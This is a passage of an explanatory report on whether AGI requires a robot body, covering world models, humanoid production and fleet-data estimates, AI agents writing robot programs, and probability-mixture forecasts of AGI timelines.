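One approach is to generate new examples. A developer trains a video model on recordings of a robot, then uses it to produce clips of the robot doing other tasks. The clips contain no commands, so another model has to estimate which movements would have produced them, according to AI Engineer's notes on a 2025 conference talk. Nvidia used this approach to make training data for GR00T N1.5 in 36 hours, and estimates that people would have needed nearly three months to collect it. These figures don't show how useful a generated example is compared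 with a real one.

A world model can also help a robot choose its next movement. Ma and colleagues trained one model that could predict actions either directly or after generating a video of what was about to happen. Its success rate on familiar simulated scenes rose from 73% to 82% when it generated the video first. Generating the video takes extra computing before each set of movements.

The best evidence from real robots comes from Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Robot Self-Improvement via Human-Video Dynamics Models*. They used human video to train three models: one that proposes actions, one that predicts their effects and one that estimates how close the robot is to finishing the task. The robot then learned from its own mistakes:

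1. It tried the task, and its successes and failures helped adapt the second and third models to its body.
2. For each failure that it could have recovered from, the models proposed corrective actions and ranked them by their predicted results.
3. The best corrections became training examples for the next version of the policy.

Across seven tasks, the success rate rose from 40% to 81% without human intervention. Human video therefore helped the robot judge and correct its own attempts, as well as giving it something to imitate. But the method still needs those attempts, so it makes robot experience more useful without replacing it.

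Nothing forces a world model's predictions to obey the laws of physics, a weakness that ordinary simulators mostly avoid. A model trained mostly on video of people succeeding may predict that a bad grip will hold, and a robot that practices inside it would learn the bad grip. Real failures help correct this, which is probably one reason Chen and colleagues included them. Touch is a harder problem because a model can't learn to predict forces that are missing from its training data.

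### How success would affect each thesis

Good substitutes for robot experience would bring T_body forward on any view, because robots could start their first real job with most of the skill already learned. If AGI has to do physical work, these substitutes could bring AGI forward too, whether or not thinking needs a body.

If the strong necessity thesis is right, the machine would still have to learn through a physical body, however good the simulator was. Simulation and human video could let that learning start sooner and perhaps finish faster. Suppose that without them, adequate robots would arrive in 2034 and need five years of learning, so AGI would arrive in 2039. If simulation and video brought the robots forward to 2031 and cut the learning to two years, AGI would arrive in 2033, provided everything else was ready.

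How much the learning could shrink depends on how much of it has to be physical, which the strong thesis leaves open. Only about 5% of GR00T 2's training hours came from robots, and people were steering those robots. If a small share like that is enough, the strong thesis adds little delay. If a machine has to learn mostly from its own physical actions, GR00T 2 has barely begun the learning it needs.

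On the weak thesis, AGI wouldn't have to wait for robots, and L could be very short. At the rate of Atlas's training, 15 years of simulated childhood would take 15 days. Harder than reaching that speed would be building a simulated world that contains whatever a child learns from, including other people.

The experiments so far have tested manual skill, so they don't show that simulation or video can supply what general intelligence needs. On the simulated tasks in RoboDojo, HumanWAM-Vanilla succeeded 33% of the time at long tasks but only 6% at tasks that needed memory and 1.5% at following open-ended instructions. Ma and colleagues attribute much of its overall shortfall to its basic design, which has no dedicated parts for memory or reasoning. Huxiu reports that, according to Anthropic, the company's general-purpose model Claude Fable 5.2 scored 64.9% on RoboDojo's two-armed tasks. HumanWAM-Vanilla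 averaged 14.2%. A robot model can therefore learn a good deal of manual skill from 50,000 hours of video and still lack abilities that general models have acquired largely without robots.

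## How fast robot fleets and investment could grow

Robots already at work can also supply training data, as Ambi's package sorters do. Fleet data is the data that many robots or vehicles record as they work. A large enough fleet might close Goldberg's data gap, so when good enough bodies arrive could depend on how many robots factories can build and customers will buy.

### How many robots there are

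Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, an April study for Epoch AI, estimated how many robots factories made in 2025 and how fast output had been doubling since 2022:

| Type | Made in 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Quadrupeds (four-legged robots) | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 8 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |
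| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |

The humanoid trend is the fastest but the least reliable. Doubling is easy when output is tiny, and most buyers so far have wanted humanoids for research or marketing, not for useful work. If the trend continued to 2031, output would reach about 75 million humanoids, which Denain and Rivière consider very speculative. They trust the trend for quadrupeds more, because companies use them for inspection and security. Chinese makers now sell a basic quadruped for about $1,600, more than 90% below Boston Dynamics' prices. Robots can therefore get much cheaper even though, as Brooks says, they can't shrink like chips.

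Growth continued in 2026. The market research firm Counterpoint Research (2026) counted more than 22,000 humanoids shipped in the first half of the year. It counted more than 16,000 in the third quarter, according to ПРАЙМ's Russian news report *Поставки гуманоидных роботов в мире в третьем квартале превысили 16 тысяч* (2026), for a total of over 38,000. Third-quarter shipments were about 45% above the quarterly average for the first half, which implies a doubling about every eight months if growth was steady. That is somewhat slower than Denain and Rivière's trend.

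Nobody has an exact count of humanoid robots. For the first half of 2026, Smart Analytics Global found 19,100, while a Chinese industry alliance claimed over 30,000 from Chinese makers alone, according to ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026). The research firm IDC put the figure at nearly 25,000, according to Gasgoo's *IDC* (2026).

Forecasts for 2030 are closer together. IDC (2026) expects shipments of more than 510,000 robots, and TechNode (2026) reports a projection of 500,000. An article on the Shanghai Stock Exchange's website (2026) reports that Morgan Stanley expects 446,000 in China, not counting robots that makers keep for their own use. These forecasts could easily be too low. In June, Fortune (2026) reported that Morgan Stanley expected Chinese sales of about 28,000 in 2026, but according to Counterpoint, the leading Chinese makers had shipped more than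 32,000 by the end of September.

### If demand suddenly surged

Denain and Rivière also consider a much faster scenario, in which robots become able to do most manual work and demand for them jumps at the end of 2027. They ask how many humanoids a year factories could be making by the end of 2030.

Wars have sped up the growth of production. US output of fighter planes grew 1.25-fold a year before the Second World War mobilization and 2.8-fold a year during it. For Soviet tanks, the rate rose from 1.32-fold to 1.91-fold. The war in Ukraine had a smaller effect on world production of the small drones that pilots steer by camera, where annual growth rose from 1.11-fold to 1.32-fold. In the cases most like robotics, war multiplied the annual growth factor by about 1.4 to 2.2.

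For humanoids, they assume that output has reached 200,000 a year when the shock comes and is doubling every nine months, which is 2.52-fold growth a year. Three years of faster growth then give:

200,000 × (2.52 × 1.4)³ ≈ 9 million a year

200,000 × (2.52 × 2.2)³ ≈ 34 million a year

Denain and Rivière rounded this to 10 to 30 million, then checked whether factories and suppliers could keep up and arrived at lower numbers.

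With unlimited money, building a new factory takes about six to nine months in China and two years or more in most Western countries. Tesla's Shanghai plant went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months. Western companies could convert existing car plants in six to ten months. Making 10 million humanoids a year would take about 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas, with roughly 40,000 people to build them and 40,000 to 120,000 to run them. A project that large is possible, but setup time would limit growth more than the project's size, because factories would spend much of 2028 getting ready and have only about two years of full-speed growth before the end of 2030.

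Most humanoid parts are plentiful, but the main exception is the precision reducer, a set of gears that turns a motor's fast, weak rotation into a slow, strong one. A humanoid typically has 20 to 40 reducers. The model that Denain and Rivière priced has six planetary reducers, and the world makes about 3 million planetary reducers a year, enough for 500,000 of these humanoids if nobody else bought any. Suppliers can expand because reducers, unlike chips, don't need clean rooms. Existing plans would support 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by 2030, and a demand shock might raise that to between 5 and 15 million.

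Combining these limits, Denain and Rivière judge that making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030 is clearly achievable, and that 5 to 10 million is plausible. More than 15 million would take unusual luck and probably simple hands. Tesla's current Optimus has about 50 actuators in each hand, and if other makers copied it, each robot might need three times as many reducers. Factories could therefore make fewer robots at first if their hands were closer to what Brooks thinks they need. The estimates leave out robots building robots and AI directing the expansion, either of which could speed it up.

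The scenario starts with robots that can already do most manual work, so it helps estimate how quickly capable robots could spread. That speed matters if AGI must do every job more cheaply than people. The scenario gives no reason to expect capable robots by 2027, and nobody can count on millions of robots to collect the data needed to make robots capable in the first place.

### Who is paying

Investment has grown even faster than most robot output. Investors put $8.5 billion into robotics in 2023, $22.1 billion in 2025 and $50.7 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to figures from the investment firm F-Prime Capital in Faisal (2026), *Robotics Funding Is Set to Nearly Triple in 2026 to $60.7 Billion*. Crunchbase's narrower count, which covers venture capital for robotics startups, rose from $4.3 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $9.9 billion a year later, according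 to Institutional Investor's *Hedge Funds Embrace Robotics*.

Much of this money has little to do with general manual skill. The self-driving company Waymo raised $16 billion in February 2026, more than three times the $4.4 billion that the newsletter Robots & Startups counted for all other robotics companies that month. If F-Prime's nine-month total includes Waymo, that one company received almost a third of it. According to PitchBook, industrial robotics startups raised about $1.7 billion of the $5.8 billion total in the last quarter of 2025, and defense and security startups raised about the same amount.

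Humanoid companies received roughly $3 billion in 2025, up from $1.4 billion in 2024, according to State of AI, an annual review of the field. The review had predicted that investment would trail off as companies struggled to find a product that customers wanted. It now says that it was wrong about investment but that its doubts about deployment may still prove right. So investors will fund humanoids for some time before the robots are useful. At $90 per useful hour of teleoperation, the entire $3 billion would buy about 33 million hours, nearly 4% of Goldberg's figure.

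Customers are also making big plans, although some reports exaggerate them. Infox.ru's *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров* (2026) describes a Toyota plan for 400,000 humanoids, but according to The Village Україна's *Toyota планує залучити 400 тисяч роботів для роботи на своїх заводах* (2026), the 400,000 include other kinds of robot and replacements for existing equipment. Toyota would put 150,000 in its own plants and 250,000 in its partners' plants, and spend up to $6.4 billion a year on automation from 2028.

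### How long a fleet would take to record 876 million hours

Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025* supplies the other number needed to estimate today's fleet. Those 16,000 robots plus the 38,000 shipped in the first nine months of 2026 make about 54,000. If each records for eight hours a day, the time to reach Goldberg's gap is:

years = 876 million ÷ (robots × 8 × 365)

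| Fleet | If every hour is useful | If a tenth of the hours are useful |
|---|---|---|
| 54,000 robots | 5.6 years | 56 years |
| 3 million robots | 37 days | 1 year |

The calculation assumes that every robot still works, runs every day and records the whole time it is running, and that all the companies pool their data. It also takes Goldberg's figure literally. If robots need only 1% as much data, the present fleet could record it in about three weeks. Since general-purpose robots haven't appeared, either they need much more data than that, or today's fleet records very little that is useful. The second explanation is at least partly right, given how most humanoids are used.

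A fixed fleet is also unrealistic. Suppose that 54,000 humanoids ship in 2026 and shipments then grow by about 75% a year, enough to reach IDC's 510,000 in 2030. Recording starts in January 2027, and no robot wears out:

| Year | Shipments | Fleet at the end of the year | Hours recorded since January 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 54,000 | 70,000 | None |
| 2027 | 95,000 | 165,000 | 0.34 billion |
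| 2028 | 166,000 | 331,000 | 1.07 billion |
| 2029 | 291,000 | 622,000 | 2.46 billion |
| 2030 | 510,000 | 1.13 million | 5.02 billion |
| 2031 | 894,000 | 2.03 million | 9.63 billion |

The fleet passes 876 million hours in the autumn of 2028. If only a tenth of the hours are useful, it reaches 876 million useful hours in late 2031, so the waste adds about three years instead of 50. Fast growth matters most if the data is poor. If shipments stayed at 54,000 a year, the fleet would still pass 876 million hours in the spring of 2029, but it would take until 2036 to reach that many useful hours if only a tenth were useful.

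### Why most of the hours would teach robots little

The Tsinghua results suggest that a fleet would learn little from repeating one task. In the investor's blog post *AI Is Getting a Body*, Beer (2026) reports that Agility's humanoid Digit has moved more than 100,000 totes, or storage bins, at a warehouse in Georgia. Digit could still learn from the last 99,000 how to deal with rare problems, such as a jammed bin, but not how to cook. Robot vacuums are the extreme case. Factories make tens of millions of them a year, but the vacuums can't learn to handle objects because they have no hands.

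Few humanoids do manual work. According to Counterpoint, more than 60% of shipments in the first half of 2026 went to entertainment, performance, research and data production. About 19% went to service and guidance, 13% to manufacturing and 5% to warehouses and logistics. IDC reports that performances, education, data collection and guided tours made up more than 85% of deployments. TechNode's source puts industrial and commercial uses at over 70%, possibly because it counts paid shows as commercial. A Counterpoint analyst quoted by Infox.ru says that use in factories and warehouses still consists mostly of pilot projects.

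If 18% of the present fleet, or fewer than 10,000 robots, works in factories and warehouses, those robots would need about 31 years to record 876 million hours. A robot that greets visitors at a theme park may learn something about walking through crowds but almost nothing about plumbing.

The data also belongs to different companies. Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026) reports that AgiBot, the largest maker, had built 20,000 humanoids by September 2026. Those robots alone would need 15 years to record 876 million hours. AgiBot's share of shipments also fell from over 43% in the first half of the year to 28.8% in the third quarter, so the fleet is becoming more divided. Growth would make this less of a problem. In the scenario above, a company with 28.8% of the fleet would have 876 million hours of its own by the spring of 2030, about a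 year and a half after the industry. But customers may not let a maker record inside their factories or homes, and some developers with strong robot models have few robots. Fortune reports that Figure, whose robots did chores in 30 unfamiliar homes, shipped a few hundred or fewer in 2025.

### Robots need customers to get data, and data to get customers

Robots need data from varied experience to become useful, but few customers will put them in varied places until they are useful. The table of fleet growth doesn't account for this, because its figures are based on the assumption that sales keep growing regardless of how much the robots learn.

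Digit's rental price shows how much work a robot has to do before an ordinary business will want it. Beer reports that Agility's investor materials assume a subscription of about $8,500 a month and compare it with a worker who costs $30 an hour. At that wage, $8,500 pays for 283 hours of work, so Digit has to work at a person's speed for more than one and a half shifts a day before it saves any money, not counting the cost of human supervision. Agility's figures may be favorable because it plans to list its shares.

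Makers can start by selling to buyers who don't need a useful robot. According to Counterpoint Research's *Chinese Enterprises Leading Global Commercialization Wave of Humanoid Robots*, entertainment and performance brought in 26% of humanoid sales revenue in 2025, and data production 22%. Companies and training centers that buy robots to produce data break the circle directly, because they can vary the work on purpose. But they earn nothing from the robots' labor, so their money has to come from investors, governments or buyers of the data.

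Developers can also start with a narrow job that pays and has some variety. Galbot's robots work in pharmacies run with the delivery company Meituan, and Infox.ru reports that the project has moved from a pilot to regular operation. A pharmacy has more kinds of objects than a line of identical bins, but fewer kinds of tasks than a home. This approach is close to Goldberg's plan and could work well, but the fleet would gain skills one kind of workplace at a time.

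### Tesla's large fleet and Waymo's small one

Self-driving cars are the best precedent for learning from a fleet. Tesla avoided the circular problem because people buy its cars to drive, whether or not the self-driving software works. By the end of 2025, customers had driven about 7 billion miles with Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which steers and brakes while the driver watches, ready to take over. At an average of 30 miles an hour, that is more than 230 million hours, over a quarter of Goldberg's figure, but all of it is practice at one skill, driving.

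Waymo has a few thousand cars, while Tesla has millions. By June 2026, Waymo had covered a little over 270 million driverless miles, or about 18 million hours if its cars averaged 15 miles an hour in city traffic. That distance is less than 4% of Tesla's supervised total from six months earlier. Yet Waymo was well ahead at driving without a human supervisor in the car. At the end of 2025, it carried passengers in several US cities with nobody at the wheel, while Tesla still put a safety monitor in each robotaxi that carried passengers in Austin. Tesla began to remove the monitors in January 2026.

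Fortune reported in November 2026 that Waymo's analysis of those 270 million miles found 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had. Although Waymo did the analysis itself, luck is unlikely to explain the difference over that distance.

Comparing Waymo with Tesla doesn't isolate the effect of data. Waymo's cars have lasers and radar as well as cameras, use detailed maps, keep to areas the company has prepared and can get help from remote staff. Tesla relies on cameras and wants its software to work almost anywhere. Tesla gained breadth from its fleet, since its customers can use the software on most US roads. Waymo reached higher reliability in fewer places with far less driving. This suggests that a big fleet may help robots most with transfer to new places, while better sensors and a restricted workplace may make them reliable sooner.

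Tesla's history also shows that data targets can be unreliable. In 2016 its chief executive, Elon Musk, expected worldwide regulatory approval of self-driving to take about 6 billion miles of driving. Tesla's customers passed that total in 2025, but in January 2026 Musk wrote that safe unsupervised driving would need roughly 10 billion miles of training data. Goldberg's estimate of 876 million hours is rougher than either of Musk's figures, and a robot fleet could reach it without acquiring general skill.

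Even Waymo's cars meet situations they can't handle. In November 2026 California barred them from freeways after several entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. They kept running on city streets, where they give more than half a million rides a week. Homes and workshops have more varied objects and tasks than roads, so robots will probably need more varied experience than cars. But robots have an advantage over cars, since a slow robot on wheels can usually stop and ask for help without endangering anyone.

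## Whether AI without a body can speed up robotics

More robots and more data help only if somebody also writes the control software, builds the simulators, designs the hands and finds out why a robot dropped a cup. If AI without a body can do much of this engineering, robots will improve faster than they have so far, and estimates of T_body that extend the past pace of robotics will be too late. T_body would also depend on T_rest, because good bodies would arrive sooner if purely digital AI progressed faster.

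Digital AI could speed up robotics even if the strong necessity thesis is true, because an AI doesn't have to be AGI to write robot software. It could help develop the robots that AGI would then need to learn with.

Forecasters should avoid counting this help twice. Brooks's estimates come from decades when engineers had almost no AI assistance, so adjusting them makes sense. But Playground's trend since September already includes some of the effect, because general language models produced much of the rise.

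### Robot programs written by AI

Researchers have used language models to write robot code since 2022, but the results did not come close to those of human engineers until 2026. *I changed my mind about world models* (Lorica, 2026) describes an approach that Ken Goldberg calls agentic robotics, in which AI agents assemble a program from ready-made modules, test it in a simulator and fix the parts that fail. In effect, AI does the "good old-fashioned engineering" that Goldberg recommends as a way around the data gap.

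The main example is Graph-as-Policy, which Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *GaP*, tested on jobs such as making popcorn on a stove:

1. One agent divides the job into stages.
2. Other agents build each stage from a library of 51 modules for seeing, grasping and planning movements.
3. The program rehearses in simulation with the objects in different positions. Agents study the failures and edit the program, and the system rejects any edit that makes it slower or less reliable in 100 new trials.
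4. The finished program runs on the robot without the agents.

The first popcorn program succeeded 33% of the time. The agents changed the grasping method, set the vision module to look for the pan's handle and adjusted where the robot put the pan down. After at most two and a half hours of rehearsal, the program succeeded 94% of the time in simulation and in 18 of 20 attempts on a real robot. On a simulated crate-washing job, the agents' program succeeded 95.3% of the time, compared with 98.7% for an expert's program.

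These jobs were easier than general manual work because the agents had information about the workspace and 3D models of the objects. The programs were also slow. The best one for filling grocery orders handled 124 items an hour, compared with an industry standard of about 500.

A November study compared more models on harder tasks. In Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Controlled Study of Models, Skills, Feedback, and Curriculum in Agentic Robotics*, each model wrote a program for a simulated robot and revised it twice after seeing how it had failed. The table gives the final success rates of two models and of programs written by people:

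| Task | Human-written | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hang up a tool | 87% | 97% | 0% |
| Put syringes in a disposal box | 90% | 45% | 30% |
| Assemble gears | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Insert a USB-C plug | 87% | 87% | 30% |
| Route a cable around pegs | 47% | 76% | 80% |
| Average | 82% | 81% | 48% |

The two models' first attempts were about equally good, at 41% and 43%. Opus 5 did better in the end because it could work out what had gone wrong. Its average was close to the human average, but it was much worse with syringes and much better with cables, so an engineer would still have to check its work task by task.

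People had also helped the models by writing skills for these particular tasks. Without those skills, 17 of the agents' 19 first programs carried or dropped a 15 cm syringe flat across a 5.5 cm opening. In *VABAR* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2026), human-written programs beat those that Opus 5 built through Graph-as-Policy in all 12 comparisons on the same simulator. On the easier gear task, the human-written programs succeeded in 100% of trials and Opus 5's in 70%. Without the module library or the system of agents around it, Opus 5 failed every trial in nine of the 12 comparisons.

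AI can therefore do much of the programming once people have prepared the modules, which could save a lot of time. In *CaP-X* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), experienced programmers needed less than a day to write a reliable program for a simple task such as stacking cubes, but two to three weeks for inserting a peg or passing an object between two arms. Their programs succeeded 88.5% of the time, and none of 12 older models matched that at the first attempt. The popcorn program took hours rather than weeks, although the task was different and nobody timed a person writing a program for it.

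Goldberg is a co-author of all four papers, so tests by unconnected groups would make the evidence stronger.

### When the agents have to use real robots

In *ENPIRE*, Xiao, Xie and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents control of experiments on real two-armed robots. The agents first wrote a reward function, a program that determines whether an attempt has succeeded. They based it on a few minutes of recorded successes and failures and on feedback from people. For inserting a pin in a hole, the function checked the pin's alignment, the gripper's height and the force on the gripper. The agents also wrote code to reset the scene after each attempt.

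After that they worked without human help. They read research papers, changed the code that trained the robot, ran the new version and studied the recordings. They reached 99% success on tasks that included inserting pins and cutting a zip tie, although the robot had up to eight tries at a task before it counted as a failure. On pin insertion they reached full reliability sooner than a leading method that relies on human corrections.

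The experiment also shows where physical work limits AI. All three agents learned to push a T-shaped block into position in simulation, but two failed on the real robot, where friction and contact vary between attempts. Using eight robots instead of one made pin insertion little more than twice as fast, cutting the time from more than an hour and a half to about 40 minutes. The robots stood idle while the agents read logs and compared notes, and the cost of running the agents rose faster than the number of robots.

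In Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025), eight of the company's researchers, none of them roboticists, programmed robot dogs in two teams. The team with Claude took about half as long as the team without it. Anthropic then had a newer model, Claude Opus 4.7, program the robot by itself (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, *Project Fetch*, 2026). On the four tasks that everyone had completed, Opus 4.7 took 9 minutes and 35 seconds, compared with 181 minutes for the team with Claude and 361 minutes for the team without it (AI Beat, 2026). But the robot dog still failed to fetch the ball (Backlist, *Anthropic's Project Fetch*, 2026).

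Goldberg's company, Ambi Robotics, has tried this commercially. Lorica reports that Ambi's agents analyzed 500 events from working robots and proposed three changes in about ten hours. Ambi then tested the changes in customers' warehouses for ten days. The tests were necessary, because two of the changes made the robots slower. The third raised output by 4.2 packages an hour, and Ambi installed it on 30% of its US fleet. Since testing took 240 hours, the whole process would have been only about 4% shorter even if the agents had needed no time.

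Simulation can replace some of these tests, and AI can now help build the simulators. Goldberg's group gave a general model a physics engine and a short video of a robot wiping ink off a metal bar. The model built a simulation in which agents improved the robot's program. In one later trial, the real robot knocked the bar over, because nobody can reliably tell an object's weight from a video.

### Faster learning as well as faster programming

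Most of these experiments produced a better program for one task. T_body would move much further if AI improved the way robots learn, because every later task would benefit. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (Han, Luo and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes gaining a skill from improving the learning process. A robot that practices grasping and drops fewer things has gained a skill. A system that detects that the robot has too little experience of slipping objects, and changes how it collects data from then on, has altered the learning process. To show that the change is an improvement, researchers would have to compare the old and new processes from the same starting skill level and with equal resources. In an early sign of such improvement, ENPIRE's agents wrote down what they had learned from inserting pins, and the notes helped them insert graphics cards.

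Forethought, a research organization, makes the most ambitious version of this argument in *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026). It expects AI running in a data center to become superhuman at AI research and then invent a learning method that needs no more examples than a person does. It also expects this method to work for physical tasks, even if it was developed on digital ones. AlphaZero used the same method to learn chess and Go, although a network trained on chess can't play Go. The transformer was first used for text and is now also used for images and robot control.

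Companies would then need only a modest amount of data. If 1,000 people in each occupation recorded their screens and wore head cameras for four months, AI would have about 300 years of experience in each job. Forethought guesses that in competitive industries, AI would learn to automate most work within a year of the explosion.

At ordinary working hours, those recordings come to about 670,000 hours per occupation, two-thirds as much as Nvidia's whole collection of human video. Collecting them is feasible if employers agree, but it is much less certain that the method will work. Forethought is unsure whether training from scratch will ever match human efficiency, and counts on at least one of several other routes to work. It also acknowledges that a shortage of data could significantly delay the automation of AI research itself. Its estimate covers only learning the work, and leaves out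 how long companies would take to build the robots and how a head camera would record what Brooks says the fingertips feel.

People who expect an industrial explosion, in which AI and robots rapidly build more factories and more robots, start from an AGI that can do any job a person can do remotely. People can already steer robot arms and fly drones from a distance, so they expect such an AGI to do the same. They also assume that today's arms and simple grippers are good enough for most industrial work once something intelligent controls them. Engineers could redesign much of the remaining work, for example by fitting connectors that suit machines, and people would do what was left, such as routing floppy cables or working by feel inside a cabinet. On this view, manufacturing enough robots takes several years, but finding out which robots to build adds little time.

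The RoboDojo trials support the assumption about hardware, since people steering the robot arms did far better than the AI models. But this argument can't make AGI arrive sooner under the strong thesis, because it starts with an AGI that didn't need robots. It matters to people whose definition of AGI includes physical work, since it implies that a machine that can do remote work would soon be able to do manual work too.

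### Trials, wear and approval

*How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a discussion in the magazine Asterisk between Ajeya Cotra of the evaluation group METR and the journalist Timothy B. Lee, covers a much later milestone, self-sufficient AI. Cotra defines this as AI that could keep growing its own population if every human died. It would have to run the mines, power plants and chip factories itself. Cotra thinks such AI will more likely than not exist within ten years. Lee puts the chance at under 10% within 20 years, and his median estimate is 50 years.

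Cotra believes that the quality of their AI limits humanoid robots more than their hardware does. If so, better AI would make existing robots useful. She expects companies to automate physical and digital work at the same time, especially in chip production, where demand gives them a strong incentive. To learn an unfamiliar job, the AI controlling a robot could read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error.

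Lee replies that work in the physical world always takes longer than people expect. Six years before the discussion, he saw Starship's delivery robots on a university campus and thought they would soon be everywhere. They worked well and needed no breakthrough, but they still aren't everywhere. He suspects that repairs, human support and thin profits slowed their spread. Once a humanoid prototype has all the necessary abilities, he expects another 10 to 20 years to pass before there are 100 million to a billion cheap, durable humanoids. He also doubts that AI will have unwritten knowledge, such as what technicians know about keeping a particular chip-making machine running.

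Testing for wear is the clearest example of work that more intelligence can't speed up. Lee gives the example of a robot whose elbow motor grinds down after a week. To show that a new elbow lasts 10,000 hours in normal use, engineers have to run it for almost 14 months without a break. Testing a hundred elbows at once reveals rare faults sooner but doesn't age any of them faster. Heavier loads speed up wear but may cause different faults from normal use. AI could reduce the number of designs that need such a test. Safety regulators may also want a long record of normal operation, and new factories take at least months to build.

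Most of Lee's reasons are about the spread of robots, so they are weaker if AGI needs only a few laboratory robots to learn with. Lee himself says cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could do most tasks if people redesigned the robots' surroundings, which is close to Cotra's view.

### What a partial speed-up does to the date

Suppose a robotics program would take ten years at the past pace. AI does a share p of the work s times faster, and the rest takes as long as before. If the parts follow one another,

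new duration = 10 × (1 − p + p ÷ s)

With 60% of the work going five times faster and 40% unchanged, the program takes 6 ÷ 5 + 4 = 5.2 years. Other values give:

| Share of the work that AI speeds up | 5 times faster | 20 times faster | Instantly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 6.8 years | 6.2 years | 6 years |
| 60% | 5.2 years | 4.3 years | 4 years |
| 80% | 3.6 years | 2.4 years | 2 years |

Raising the share of work that AI can speed up from 60% to 80% saves more time than making AI infinitely fast at the original 60%. Better simulators may therefore matter more than cleverer programmers, because they let AI speed up more of the work. Nobody has measured the share or the speedup for robotics as a whole. Ambi's ten hours of analysis and ten days of testing suggest that the share is small for improvements to robots already in service, while the popcorn program suggests that it is large for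 new tasks that can be simulated well.

The formula also shows how T_body depends on when digital AI becomes useful. If the program has this help from its start in January 2027, it ends in early 2032 instead of at the end of 2036. If the help arrives only in January 2030, the remaining seven years of work take 3.6 years, and the program ends in the summer of 2033. A three-year delay in digital AI therefore delays robots by about a year and a half.

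AI can bring T_body forward and still lengthen the implied delay, if it speeds up everything else that AGI needs by more. Suppose that without AI's help, everything else would be ready at the start of 2035 and robots at the start of 2037. If AI brings everything else forward to 2029 but robots only to early 2032, the implied delay grows from two years to about three, although AGI arrives nearly five years sooner.

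## How to weight the claim in a probability forecast

A forecaster doesn't have to decide whether AGI needs a body before estimating when it will arrive. Someone who is unsure can estimate the chance of AGI by a given year under each thesis, then average these chances according to how likely each thesis is to be true. Statisticians call this a mixture:

P(AGI by t) = Σ P(H) × P(AGI by t | H)

Here t is the year, H is one of the theses, and the vertical bar means "if H is true". The theses must cover every possibility without overlapping, so their probabilities add up to 100%.

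### An example for 2035

Suppose a forecaster uses a cognitive definition of AGI and makes these invented estimates:

| Thesis | Chance that it is true | Chance of AGI by 2035 if it is true | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong necessity thesis | 10% | 10% | 1% |
| Weak necessity thesis | 30% | 40% | 12% |
| Neither | 60% | 70% | 42% |
| Total | 100% | | 55% |

If the forecaster ignored the claim, the forecast would be 70%, so taking it seriously lowers the forecast by 15 percentage points. The weak thesis accounts for nine of those points and the strong thesis for six. The strong thesis would delay AGI much more, but the forecaster thinks the weak one is three times as likely.

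Other weights give other answers, with the same chances under each thesis:

| Strong | Weak | Neither | Chance of AGI by 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 100% | 70% |
| 5% | 15% | 80% | 62.5% |
| 10% | 30% | 60% | 55% |
| 30% | 40% | 30% | 40% |
| 60% | 30% | 10% | 25% |
| 100% | 0% | 0% | 10% |

Moving ten points of probability from "neither" to the strong thesis lowers the forecast by six points, while moving them to the weak thesis lowers it by three.

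The total also depends on the chances under each thesis. The 10% for the strong thesis is the chance that T_body + L is 2035 or earlier and that everything else is ready by then. Someone who expects capable robots in 2028 and a short period of learning might put that chance at 50%, which would raise the total from 55% to 59%. Someone who thinks that computer networks and proof checkers already supply the experience the weak thesis demands would put the chance under that thesis at 70%, the same as under "neither", which would raise the total from 55% to 64%. The forecast can therefore depend more on what counts as a responsive world than on how soon robots improve.

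To get a median date, the forecaster has to repeat the calculation for other years. These figures are also invented, and the weights are again 10%, 30% and 60%:

| Year | If strong | If weak | If neither | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 1% | 15% | 45% | 32% |
| 2035 | 10% | 40% | 70% | 55% |
| 2040 | 30% | 60% | 80% | 69% |
| 2050 | 60% | 80% | 90% | 84% |

This forecaster's median date for AGI is about 2031 if neither thesis is true and about 2047 if the strong thesis is true. The mixture has a median of about 2034, so the possibility of a 16-year delay moves the median by only three years.

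The definition of AGI doesn't belong in the mixture, because it is a choice and not an uncertain fact. If the definition requires physical work, the forecaster would have to lower all three chances, including the 70%.

### A body as a compulsory step

Another way to forecast is to list everything that has to happen and multiply the probabilities. Putting a robot on that list treats it as certain that AGI needs one.

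The best-known forecast of this kind comes from Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely*, an entry in a contest run by the funder Open Philanthropy. Their definition is demanding. By 2043, AI must be able to do nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less, which they set at $25 an hour, and it must already be at work on a large scale. An AI as intelligent as a person but too expensive for most jobs wouldn't qualify. They multiplied ten probabilities, each of which assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded:

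| Step | Chance by 2043 |
|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms for AGI | 60% |
| They find a way for AGI to learn faster than people do | 40% |
| The cost of running AGI falls below $25 an hour for the equivalent of one person | 16% |
| Companies invent cheap, good robots and make them in large numbers | 60% |
| Chip and electricity production grows enough | 46% |
| Regulation doesn't derail progress | 70% |
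| AI itself doesn't cause a delay | 90% |
| War doesn't derail progress | 70% |
| Pandemics don't derail it | 90% |
| A severe depression doesn't derail it | 95% |
| All ten | 0.4% |

The robot step follows from the definition, since most jobs need hands. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders don't argue that thinking requires a body, and they invite readers who consider robots unnecessary to enter 100% for that step.

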